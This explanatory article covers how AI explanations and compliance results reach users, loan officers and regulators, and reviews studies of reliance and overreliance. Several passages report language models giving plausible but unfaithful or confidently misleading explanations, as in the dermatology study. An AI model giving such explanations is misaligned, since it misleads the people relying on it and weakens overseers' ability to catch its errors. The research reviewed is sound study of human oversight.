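# How AI justifications and compliance results are presented to users and regulators

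## What is an AI justification, what is a compliance result, and who reads them?

An AI justification is the set of reasons that an AI system, a person or other software gives for one of the system's outputs or actions. A compliance result is a finding on whether a system met a stated rule, such as a law, a company policy or a technical standard. It may or may not include the supporting evidence. Explainable AI (XAI), the research field that develops methods for making AI systems understandable, deals mostly with justifications. Compliance results come from testing, auditing and official supervision. Most readers of either did not build the system and cannot inspect it, so they depend on the letter, chart, score or report they receive.

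### One refused loan and its readers

Lending is a common example in this research. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) presents a lending case to legal experts. In it, a bank scores each applicant's risk with a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, and lends only if the score is below 0.5. The model was 81.5% accurate on German credit records. The experts saw two refusals, one of a customer who really was a high risk and one of a customer who was not.

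Four kinds of reader see something of such a refusal, and each has a different decision to make.

| Reader | Sees | Must decide | Needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A refusal with reasons | Whether to accept it, contest it, or change something and reapply | Which facts counted, whether they are correct, and what would alter the answer |
| Loan officer | A recommendation with an explanation | Whether to follow or override it | Whether the model is right about this applicant |
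| Compliance team | Test results | Whether the bank may use the model, and within what limits | How often and for whom the model errs, and whether it meets lending law and bank policy |
| Supervisor | A report from the bank | Whether the bank obeys the rules, and whether to step in | What the bank tested, what it found, and how far the evidence reaches |

The loan officer is an overseer, a person with the task and the power to check, correct or stop an AI system. A supervisor is an official, for example at a financial authority, who checks whether regulated firms obey the rules.

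An explanation that suits one of these readers may be useless to another. In *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) distinguish local explanations, which cover one decision, from global ones, which cover a model's behaviour as a whole. Customers mostly want local explanations, while developers, validators and regulators want global ones. Confusing the two can mislead readers. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) gives the example of a model in which income carries half the weight overall, but credit history decided the particular case.

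Bank staff may see something much simpler than either. One bank in *Exploring Explainable AI in the Financial Sector* (2021) showed its employees AI assessments of mortgages in traffic-light colours. The banks in that study used AI alongside their ordinary lending rules, and most refusals of consumer credit came from those rules. Explaining the AI mattered most when its recommendation differed from the older system's.

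The compliance team uses different material. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which US bank regulators issued jointly, describes how a bank's validators should examine a model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what later happened, and keep checking it as customers and markets change. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with enough independence to object and enough influence to get changes made. The guidance is not enforceable and does not cover generative AI.

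### How a justification differs from a compliance result

An AI justification, such as "We refused this application because existing debts take up too much of the income", is a claim about one applicant. A compliance result, such as "The model refuses equally creditworthy applicants from different ethnic groups at similar rates", is a claim about the model's decision rule and the evidence from testing it, so no single application could confirm it. An applicant can therefore get a true reason from a model that breaks the law, or be wrongly refused by one that passed every test.

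If Massachusetts's allegations are right, the student lender Earnest Operations failed in both respects. For a time, it used a model that counted the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. According to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, employees who refused an application had to pick the reasons from a drop-down menu. Some versions of the menu left out education variables that the models used, and when the real reason was missing, employees picked another. Earnest also tried a model that generated reasons automatically. It sometimes failed to produce a specific reason, and an employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the application without being able to see how that model worked.

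Those complaints concern justifications. The state also alleged that scoring by college penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones, and that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, the legal term for a practice that falls harder on one group. Company policy required written certification that each new lending criterion complied with the fair lending policy, but the compliance officer never received one. Earnest denied the allegations and settled for $2.5 million. The agreement is dated July 10, 2025, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025).

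If every refusal letter had named the college, each applicant would have had a true reason, but none could have told from it that the variable hurt some groups more than others. Seeing that requires comparing many applicants.

*What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) makes a related distinction between a system having a property, such as fairness, and a person being able to know that it does. Explanations and test reports mainly help people know whether a system has the property. They can prompt someone to repair an unfair model, but they do not repair it themselves. A bare "compliant" does little even to inform the reader, because it provides no test, data or threshold to examine.

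### The main kinds of explanation

An explanation is any account of how or why a system produced an output. It is a justification when someone offers it to support that output.

*Feature importance* shows how much each input contributed to the result. For example, an applicant's debts might raise the risk score most, a short credit history might raise it a little, and a steady job might lower it. SHAP, a widely used method, uses a formula from game theory to divide the score among the inputs. LIME slightly alters the applicant's data, reruns the model on the altered versions and fits a simpler model to the results.

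A *counterfactual* describes the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. In an example that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues quote, an applicant with an income of £30,000 is told that £45,000 would have secured the loan. Applicants cannot make some changes. Górski imagines a model that would have approved an applicant if they were 50 or younger, and contrasts this with *actionable recourse*, which includes only steps a person can take, such as cancelling credit cards.

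Explanations by *similar cases* compare the applicant with earlier ones. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) recommend this format for a loan officer, who can check an approval against similar applicants the bank also approved. But *Generating User-friendly Explanations for Loan Denials using GANs* (2019) points out that refused applicants gain almost nothing from hearing that their credit score resembled somebody else's.

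A *decision rule* gives the conditions that lead to an outcome, such as refusing applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income and whose accounts are under two years old. LORE, one of the methods that State and colleagues showed to their experts, pairs the rule behind a refusal with a similar rule that leads to approval.

A language model, a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce more of it, can write about a decision in *free text*, such as "Your existing commitments are high for your income." The decision may be its own or another system's. Many language models also produce a reasoning trace, which is step-by-step text that comes before the answer. The user may see it in full or in altered form. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself with software tools, also leaves an action trace, which is a record of the pages it opened, files it changed and tools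 it used. If an agent handled the loan application, an overseer could compare the credit records it looked up with the reasons it wrote.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A faithful explanation states what actually produced the output, while a plausible one sounds right to its reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) stresses that an explanation can have either quality without the other. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines an explanation as plausible if it convinces people of the model's prediction, whether or not that prediction is correct.

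Suppose the loan model marked an applicant down for their college, but the letter gave their debts as the reason. Lenders do refuse people over debts, so the applicant believes it, pays off a credit card, applies again and gets the same refusal. They never learn the real reason, which they might have contested. An odd or garbled letter would at least have made them ask why. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when faithfulness has legal consequences.

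Developers can produce plausible but unfaithful explanations without intending to. Training a text generator on reasons that people wrote rewards text that resembles human reasons, whether or not it reflects the model's computation. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that language models' explanations of their own answers also favor plausibility over faithfulness, partly because of how developers train the models and partly because most evaluations look only at plausibility. Explanations shown as charts can be unfaithful too. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that methods such as SHAP and LIME can misrepresent the model, that a small change in the data can produce a drastically different explanation, and that no accepted measure of an explanation's correctness exists. Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they test faithfulness through proxies. These proxies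 rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results, which is why *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about such tests, still counts faithfulness as an open problem.

Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, distinguish explanations that come from the decision process itself, such as the branch a decision tree followed, from rationalisations that software constructs afterwards from the inputs and outputs. How much the difference matters depends on the use. They think an acceptable story may be better than the true one when a service robot has surprised its user, but they require the true reason for compliance and accountability. They also warn that readers may be unable to tell which kind of explanation they have been given.

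Górski doubts that applicants need to know a model's inner workings. A judge explains a decision by setting out facts, legal provisions and an argument, not by reporting which neurons fired, and Górski wants the same from a lender. This is a persuasive view of the form an explanation should take, since a list of weights helps few applicants, but it doesn't ensure that the explanation gives the model's actual reasons. A well-argued letter that cites a reason the model never used would still lead the applicant to pay off the wrong debt.

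### Trust and reliance

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) defines trust as psychological confidence in a system and reliance as practical dependence on it. People report trust on a questionnaire and show reliance by acting on the AI's advice, and they can do one without the other. For example, a loan officer may say she distrusts the model and still accept all its recommendations because the queue is long.

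The two refusals in State and colleagues' scenario show the possible errors. An officer who upholds the refusal of the customer who was not a high risk overrelies on the model, because she follows it when it is wrong. An officer who overturns the refusal of the high-risk customer underrelies on it, because she rejects it when it is right. Researchers have formulas for both errors. Calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how likely the system is to be right in the case at hand, would avoid many of them. An explanation that makes both refusals look equally well founded raises trust without calibrating it. Some employers may not mind this, since according to Langer and colleagues' review, the organisations that deploy a system want their staff to accept it, while the staff need to know when to doubt it.

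### From the system to the decision

In Langer and colleagues' account, an explanation method gives readers information, which improves their understanding and so helps meet their needs. Context affects how well the later steps work. If we include the screen or letter that presents the explanation, the full sequence is system, explanation, display, reading and decision, and it can fail at any step.

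The system may be wrong or may use a variable it should not. A faithful explanation then accurately reports a bad reason, which helps only if somebody recognises the reason as bad. The explanation may also be unfaithful or unstable. Even when the explanation is good, the display can leave out important parts of it. Earnest's drop-down menu allegedly had no entry for some of the real reasons, and a traffic-light display cannot show which fact about the applicant turned it red.

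AI explanations are harder to read than developers tend to assume. State and colleagues received completed questionnaires from nine specialists in EU data protection law and found that the explanations were hard to understand and lacked information. Nine people are too few to represent the profession, and the researchers don't claim otherwise, but these specialists were better prepared than the average bank customer. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite an estimate that people can understand only about seven rules at a time. A full account of a complex model would need far more, so someone has to shorten it, which makes it somewhat less faithful to the model.

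A reader who understands a justification or compliance result may still be unable to act on it. The applicant may have no route of appeal, and the officer may lack the time or authority to override the decision. The authority to override also introduces errors. The Attorney General alleged that until 2018, underwriters at Earnest could override the model without written criteria and without routinely recording their reasons, and that some applicants with similar finances got different outcomes.

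Compliance results pass through a similar chain, with a test instead of an explanation. The test may measure the wrong thing, the report may omit the test's limits, or the result may never reach the person who should act on it, as with the certifications that Earnest's compliance officer allegedly never saw.

Researchers have studied these links unevenly. Langer and colleagues found more than 100 publications that present explainability as indispensable for needs such as fairness or legal compliance, most of which offered no empirical test. A survey that State and colleagues cite found user studies for only about a fifth of explanation methods.

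## How can researchers tell whether an explanation has helped its reader?

Researchers usually test an explanation by giving one group of people an AI's advice with the explanation, giving another group the same advice without it, and comparing the groups' decisions. The explanation has clearly helped if its readers accept more of the AI's right answers without accepting more of its wrong ones. To find that out, researchers need to know what each person would have answered without the AI.

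### The standard experiment

The usual design comes from research on human advice, where psychologists call it a judge-advisor system. A person gives an answer, receives advice and then gives a final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) used it in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* with 200 people recruited online, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each review, participants answered alone and rated their confidence, then saw the AI's verdict and could change their answer. One group saw only the verdict, while the other also saw the words that had counted for or against that verdict, highlighted using LIME. Each right answer earned a 12-cent bonus.

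Researchers need to record people's answers before they see the AI's, because final answers alone don't show whether the AI changed them. Suppose a loan officer and a model both refuse an applicant who would have repaid. The officer may have already decided to refuse, in which case the model only confirmed her mistake, or she may have meant to approve the loan until the model changed her mind.

### Satisfaction, trust, comprehension and accuracy

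Most experiments add a questionnaire to measure self-reported trust and satisfaction (whether readers found the explanation clear or useful). Other measures are comprehension, which is whether readers correctly understand how the system works, and decision accuracy, which is the share of their final answers that are right.

An explanation can improve one of these without changing the others. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) measured all four in a loan task with 306 people. Participants judged ten applicants, first alone and then with advice from a model that was right 70% of the time. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The other groups could also explore explanations through a dashboard, one of two scripted chatbots, or a chatbot that ran on a language model.

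Satisfaction barely varied among the four explanation interfaces. People who used the dashboard or a scripted chatbot rated the system as more understandable and predictable than the control group did, but not as more reliable, and their general trust was no higher. Accuracy was 62% in the control group and between 63% and 67% in the other groups, but the difference was not statistically significant. In their abstract, He and colleagues say the chatbots led to better understanding and higher trust than the dashboard, but they found no significant advantage on either in their tests.

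Researchers in one study measured comprehension by comparing the three facts that participants said had most influenced their own decisions with SHAP's ranking of what had influenced the model. Participants who used the language-model chatbot matched the ranking worst. The test is imperfect because someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would also score badly.

Measuring trust is a poor substitute for observing reliance. In an experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people who reported relying on the AI followed its advice more often, but their reports accounted for only about 18% of the variation in what they did. Schemmer and colleagues found that highlighting words changed people's behaviour but not their trust, which stayed at about 4.4 on a seven-point scale. A 2026 workflow experiment also found trust and reliance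 to be distinct. Trust is still worth measuring because, in the hotel-review experiment, people who trusted the AI more were more likely to switch to its right answers and less likely to resist its wrong ones.

### Two measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer and colleagues set aside the cases in which the person's first answer already matches the advice, because nobody can tell from those whom the person relied on. They then calculate two shares:

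- **Relative AI reliance** covers cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice was right. It is the share in which the person switches to the advice.
- **Relative self-reliance** covers cases in which the first answer was right and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which the person holds firm.

Both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice would score 1 on each. Few people could reach that, because some of an AI's errors follow no pattern a reader could learn to spot.

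In a hypothetical study, a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions alone, then sees the AI's advice and answers again. Researchers can compare the final answers with and without an explanation.

| First answer and advice | Cases | Right in the end, without explanation | Right in the end, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 56 | 56 |
| Only the AI right | 24 | 12 | 18 |
| Only the person right | 14 | 10 | 5 |
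| Neither right | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 79 |

With the explanation, relative AI reliance rises from 12 in 24 (50%) to 18 in 24 (75%). Relative self-reliance falls from 10 in 14 (71%) to 5 in 14 (36%). Accuracy rises by one point, but the number of cases in which the person abandons a right answer for wrong advice rises from 4 to 9. If those 9 cases are creditworthy applicants whom a loan officer would otherwise have approved, the extra point of accuracy may not be worth it.

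The table assumes that people never change an answer that the AI agrees with. Schemmer and colleagues make the same assumption when they work out how the two measures affect accuracy. The assumption could be wrong, because an odd explanation might make someone doubt an answer that they and the AI both had right, or notice an error that both had made.

The example also shows how demanding their definition of appropriate reliance is. It covers only people who, with advice, do better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Here the person alone scores 70 and the AI alone scores 80, so neither 78 without the explanation nor 79 with it is enough. To beat the AI, the person must gain more cases by keeping a right answer against wrong advice than they lose by refusing right advice. Without the explanation, the person gains 10 and loses 12, and with it, the person gains 5 and loses 6.

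The loan experiment produced a similar pattern. Average relative self-reliance was 0.57 in the control group, but 0.29 with the dashboard and 0.11 with the language-model chatbot. Relative AI reliance rose from 0.35 to between 0.48 and 0.60, although the increase was statistically significant for only one of the chatbots. These averages are rough because the model was right in seven of ten cases, so each participant had only three chances to resist wrong advice.

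The two measures need not move in opposite directions. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, highlighted words raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, a result of borderline statistical significance. Relative self-reliance fell from 72% to 69%, which could easily be chance.

### Telling good advice from bad

People who accept more correct advice may have become better at recognising it, or they may be accepting more advice of every kind. Researchers can distinguish the two using signal detection theory, a method for studying how people pick out a signal from noise. Similarly, a smoke alarm can catch more fires because it has a better sensor or because its sensitivity has been turned up, but only the higher sensitivity causes more false alarms from burnt toast.

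For AI advice, the hit rate *H* is the share of right advice that people follow, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of wrong advice that they follow. In the two-answer experiment, researchers count only advice that contradicts the first answer, so *H* equals relative AI reliance and *F* is one minus relative self-reliance. The function *Z* converts each rate into a position on a bell curve. Two formulas then give the results:

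- Discrimination: *d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)*. A higher value means that the person is better at telling right advice from wrong.
- Response bias: *c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]*. A positive value means that the person tends to reject advice, and a negative value that they tend to accept it.

In the 100-case example, the explanation lowers discrimination from 0.57 to 0.31 and moves response bias from 0.28 to −0.52. The person becomes worse at judging the advice and much more willing to take it. Accuracy still rises slightly because when the person and the AI disagree, the AI is right more often. Someone who accepted all the advice without reading it would score 80, which is higher than either result in the table.

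Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection to people who must catch a system's inaccurate or unfair outputs. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, built on this approach to reanalyse ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. When correct advice contradicted people's first answers, they adopted it in only 34% of cases. They resisted wrong advice in 80% of cases, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because they mostly kept their first answer whatever the advice was.

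The remedy depends on whether the problem is discrimination (how well people tell the AI's correct advice from its incorrect advice) or response bias (their general tendency to accept or reject it). In one dataset, on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%, so people could have gained by accepting more advice. In another, on the sentiment of book reviews, people were slightly more accurate than the AI and already had little bias for or against its advice, so any large gain had to come from better discrimination. Across 16 conditions with explanations, Berger and colleagues found no clear overall pattern in either discrimination or response bias.

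A combined score can hide whether an explanation helped people tell right advice from wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the form of the advice. But the researchers detected no difference between the effects on following right and wrong advice, and they warn against treating the gain as evidence that people got better at telling the two apart.

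Signal detection can also describe how people judge the task itself. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) asked 290 people whether sets of 16 words contained a given theme. Accuracy did not differ significantly between groups, but people who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to answer yes. This shift was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation and signs of the AI's uncertainty. People who knew more about the task were better at it but no less prone to the shift.

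A lower threshold for answering yes is not always a fault, and the people without AI help were strict to begin with. It matters more when answering yes means accusing somebody of a crime. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) therefore defines overreliance as a threshold too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one too strict.

### How inconsistently studies measure reliance

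*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments published since 2018. Sixteen reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, 10 relative AI reliance, nine relative self-reliance and only eight underreliance. The review excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching, so it covers the field's most careful work on this question.

The studies define overreliance in different ways. Ten took what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, which counts anyone who ends up agreeing with wrong advice as overreliant, even someone who had already made the same mistake. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which does not count that person as overreliant. The remaining two classified outcomes by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental. Under their scheme, someone who switches from a wrong answer to the AI's correct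 one shows "beneficial over-reliance", which is appropriate reliance in the traditional view.

To show how much the choice of measure matters, the table below applies the traditional definition of overreliance and several formulas from *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) to the same behaviour in the 100 invented cases.

| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: right final answers, out of all cases | 78% | 79% |
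| Agreement fraction: final answers that match the AI's, out of all cases | 78% | 89% |
| Switch fraction: switches to the AI's answer, out of all first disagreements | 42% | 71% |
| Accuracy after disagreement: right final answers, out of all first disagreements | 58% | 61% |
| Overreliance, traditional: wrong advice accepted, out of all wrong advice | 50% | 75% |
| Overreliance, Schemmer and colleagues: wrong advice accepted, out of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 29% | 64% |

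Researchers could truthfully report from the same results that the explanation made almost no difference, that overreliance rose by half, or that it more than doubled. Readers comparing two studies therefore need the underlying counts, or at least the denominators.

### Do long, artificial studies exaggerate overreliance?

Participants in these experiments often judge 20 to 50 cases in a row, with little at stake. They may get bored and start clicking "agree", in which case some of the overreliance would come from the experiment rather than from the AI or its explanations.

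In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues asked 47 people to identify the occupations of people described in 50 short biographies, with an AI's help. Some did all 50 in one sitting, while others did ten sets of five, at least an hour apart. Each set contained one wrong AI prediction, so the researchers could track overreliance over time. It began at around 45% and generally rose by about 1.5 percentage points with each set, while people spent less and less time on each task.

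That fits the complacency objection, but the short sessions did not solve the problem. One analysis found more overreliance among the people who took them, and another found no significant difference. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so a design meant to be less tiring may have been just as tiring. People may also come to trust an AI as they get used to it, however the tasks are spaced. With 47 people in four groups, Zhang and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right.

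Other experiments suggest that long runs are not the only cause. Benk and Miller gave people only 20 puzzles. Thresholds fell between the first ten and the last ten among people who saw an AI recommendation, with or without an explanation, but not among people who did the same number of puzzles without AI help. A study by He and colleagues found heavy overreliance after only ten loan decisions, although boredom may have contributed there too, because the group using a language-model chatbot took 62 minutes on average, compared with 22 for the control group.

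Complacency could inflate the overall rate of overreliance in an experiment, so researchers should not treat a figure such as 45% as a forecast for a bank or hospital. But it is less likely to create a difference between groups that do equally long series of tasks, unless the explanations themselves make people tire faster or pay less attention.

The standard experiment, in which people answer alone before seeing the AI's advice, may also understate overreliance. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that answering first prepares people to question the advice and may anchor them to their own answer. Many workers see the AI's recommendation before they have formed a view. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review nevertheless used this design, because the newer measures require a first answer.

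Results also depend on the cases and participants researchers choose. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, but they selected reviews so that its advice was wrong half the time, which gave them enough errors to study. Participants who see so many errors may become more suspicious than users of the real system would be. According to Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay participants, and about a third simulated the AI. Most of the measures also require a yes-or-no decision with a known right answer, so they are hard to apply to a language model's written advice, which may be partly right.

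## Do explanations improve people's decisions or only increase their agreement with the AI?

On average, adding an explanation to an AI's advice improves people's decisions only slightly, and most of the benefit comes from the advice itself. But results differ widely. Some explanations help people catch the AI's mistakes, while others mainly make them agree with it more often, whether it is right or wrong.

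### The pooled evidence

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis of 33 experiments from 27 articles. It combines their results, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Participants chose between fixed options, and Haag compared how often they chose correctly. Because the tasks varied, Haag measured effects in standard deviations, which reflect how much individual scores vary.

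People who received AI advice with an explanation scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people who worked without help. They scored only 0.09 standard deviations higher than people who received the same kind of advice without an explanation. If a study's standard deviation were 15 percentage points, those differences would be about 8 points and just over 1 point.

Even 0.09 may overstate the benefit of explanations over plain advice. Haag rated each experiment's risk of bias, which rises, for instance, when researchers don't say how they assigned people to groups or drop many participants from the analysis. The benefit was 0.28 in the experiments with a high risk and 0.11 in those with some concerns. In the low-risk experiments it was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

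No type of explanation clearly did best. Feature importance had an effect of 0.11, similar cases 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but the differences between them could be due to chance. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer and other researchers (2022) covered only nine articles. It also found a small benefit over AI advice alone, but that benefit was not statistically significant.

These averages measure only accuracy, so they can hide a rise in overreliance, as in the 100-case example. Haag also didn't study free-text explanations from language models separately. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested such explanations and found that they made people rely on the AI somewhat more without substantially changing their accuracy, however persuasive the explanations were.

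### Skin diagnosis by lay people and doctors

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that an explanation can raise average accuracy and still make the AI's mistakes more harmful. In the study, 623 lay people tried to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each judged 12 photographs, and the AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. Some also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, some saw similar images with the same diagnosis, and some read an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

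The table shows how much lay people's accuracy changed with each kind of help, in percentage points.

| What people saw | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With language-model text | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The formats that most improved decisions when the AI was right also harmed them most when it was wrong. We would expect this pattern if explanations increased agreement with the AI whether or not it was right. The overall differences between formats were not statistically significant, but when the AI was wrong, language-model text did more harm than the prediction alone, and that difference was statistically significant.

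The text improved average accuracy because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, it raised accuracy by 4.8 points on images the AI got right and lowered it by 6.5 points on those the AI got wrong. If those effects held for a less accurate AI, the text would lower average accuracy when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. The threshold would be higher if the mistakes the AI causes are worse than those it prevents. That may well be true here, because most of the lay people's improvement came from recognising harmless moles, and missing a melanoma is more dangerous than mistaking a harmless mole for one.

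These figures come from the preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) gives the same figures for the text (13.4 and 21.1 points) and for the prediction alone when the AI was wrong (14.6 points).

The misleading explanations often presented an ambiguous feature as a sign of disease, but rarely described a feature that wasn't there. In one case, the AI mistook an irregular but harmless mole for melanoma, and the explanation pointed out that the mole's two halves didn't match. A reader could see the mismatch in the photograph and become more confident in the wrong answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to the language model may have encouraged a confident tone.

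They also tested 153 primary care physicians on a much harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each image. Without AI, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points on average. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with language-model text, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. That is true of the averages, but it doesn't establish that the text made them less accurate.

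Wrong advice barely changed the doctors' accuracy, but this is weaker evidence than it seems for Xu and colleagues' conclusion that expertise protected them. The doctors had very few correct diagnoses before seeing the advice, so their accuracy had little room to fall. A doctor could also switch from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis without losing accuracy.

A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives some support to the idea that expertise helps. The students were more often "deferential", meaning they got no image right when the AI was wrong. But this label also fits people who would have missed those images without any advice, so it can't establish whether the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead, as the study also concludes. Deferential lay people were less accurate on their own (66% against 73%), but weaker participants are more likely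 to get the label even if they ignore the AI.

The doctors' confidence tracked their accuracy much better with the text than without AI, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08. For lay people who received wrong advice, the text weakened the link between confidence and accuracy.

Xu and colleagues also varied whether participants judged each image before or after seeing the AI's advice. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy for lay people or doctors. The share of deferential lay people was about 8 points higher when the AI's advice came first, but this gap was not significant after the researchers adjusted for other differences between participants. Among doctors who read language-model text, the deferential share was 19 points higher. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as a weak point in doctors' resistance to bad advice. However,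 the 153 doctors were spread over eight combinations of format and order, with about 19 in each, so the gap amounts to three or four people.

Explanations may help specialists more than they help general doctors. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists scored 79.9% with AI advice alone and 82.7% with advice and explanations. With the explanations, 34 of them did better and 20 did worse. The same doctors took part in both phases, and Haag excluded studies with this design from the meta-analysis because practice in one phase can affect results in the next.

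### Screening proposals at MIT Solve

In medicine, a later test can often show who was right, but many other professional judgements have no such test. A field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social-impact projects, examined one of these judgements. In the experiment, 72 experts and 156 volunteers from its community made 3,002 decisions about whether 48 health proposals should advance. Some screeners worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons.

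The researchers changed their conclusions as they revised the paper. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making* describes the 2024 version, which took a favourable view. Screeners with AI help were 9 points more likely to fail a proposal, which the institute presented as greater rigour. The institute also called the written reasons particularly effective for subjective criteria.

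Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) reported in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* that people made better decisions with AI help than alone, whether the AI gave only a recommendation or also gave written reasons. Adding the reasons did not improve decisions further, but it made people more likely to follow the recommendation, especially when the AI recommended rejection.

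The latest version is more critical. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes that version's finding that recommendations improved decision quality only when they came without reasons. In both later versions, therefore, adding reasons increased compliance but did not improve decisions beyond what bare advice achieved. The versions differ on whether people who read the reasons still made better decisions than people with no AI.

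According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, screeners agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not they saw its reasons, compared with 54% when they worked alone. Overall agreement rates would therefore have hidden the effect of the reasons, which was greatest for rejections. Screeners who read the reasons turned down more proposals that should have advanced, and they less often correctly rejected bad advice, which the researchers call a "productive override".

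"Should have advanced" here means that a panel of four experts would have advanced the proposal. Nobody knows which proposals would have succeeded, and a panel can also miss an unconventional idea. Wrongly rejecting a proposal is also worse than wrongly advancing one, because more reviewers will see a weak proposal that passes the first screening, but nobody will look again at a rejected one.

The AI's advice can still be useful. MIT Solve's *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* reports that the organisation's screening tool halved the time needed to review more than 2,900 applications in 2025. It also says that novice reviewers gained most from AI help, which fits the idea that people with less expertise benefit more from good advice but are less able to detect bad advice.

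### Why people accept explained mistakes

One account is that people treat an explanation as a sign of competence. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) draws on dual-process theory, which holds that people mostly make decisions with quick mental shortcuts and only sometimes reason carefully. Someone who sees a fluent, detailed explanation may conclude that the system is competent without examining the details. Lane and colleagues' results fit this account because screeners followed the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria.

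The other account is that people consider whether checking is worth the effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed it in 2023 after five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), overreliance in these studies depended on how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to use and how much money was at stake. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Vasconcelos gives the example of a reading test in which studying the AI's explanation took as much work as reading the passage, so people sensibly did neither and accepted the answer. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* makes the related argument that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the reader verify the AI's answer.

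We can write this account as a rule. Checking pays when:

*error rate × chance of finding the error × loss from missing it > effort of checking*

Suppose a loan officer's AI is wrong in one case out of ten, a careful check finds half of its errors, and each error she misses costs £100. A check is then worth 0.1 × 0.5 × £100 = £5. If her time costs £30 an hour, she should spend up to ten minutes on it. Changing any one of these numbers can greatly change how long she should spend.

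| Situation | Error rate | Chance of finding the error | Loss | Value of a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10% | 50% | £100 | £5 |
| Explanation makes errors easier to spot | 10% | 80% | £100 | £8 |
| Reader lacks the knowledge to judge | 10% | 5% | £100 | 50p |
| AI is more accurate | 2% | 50% | £100 | £1 |
| Mistakes are more serious | 10% | 50% | £1,000 | £50 |

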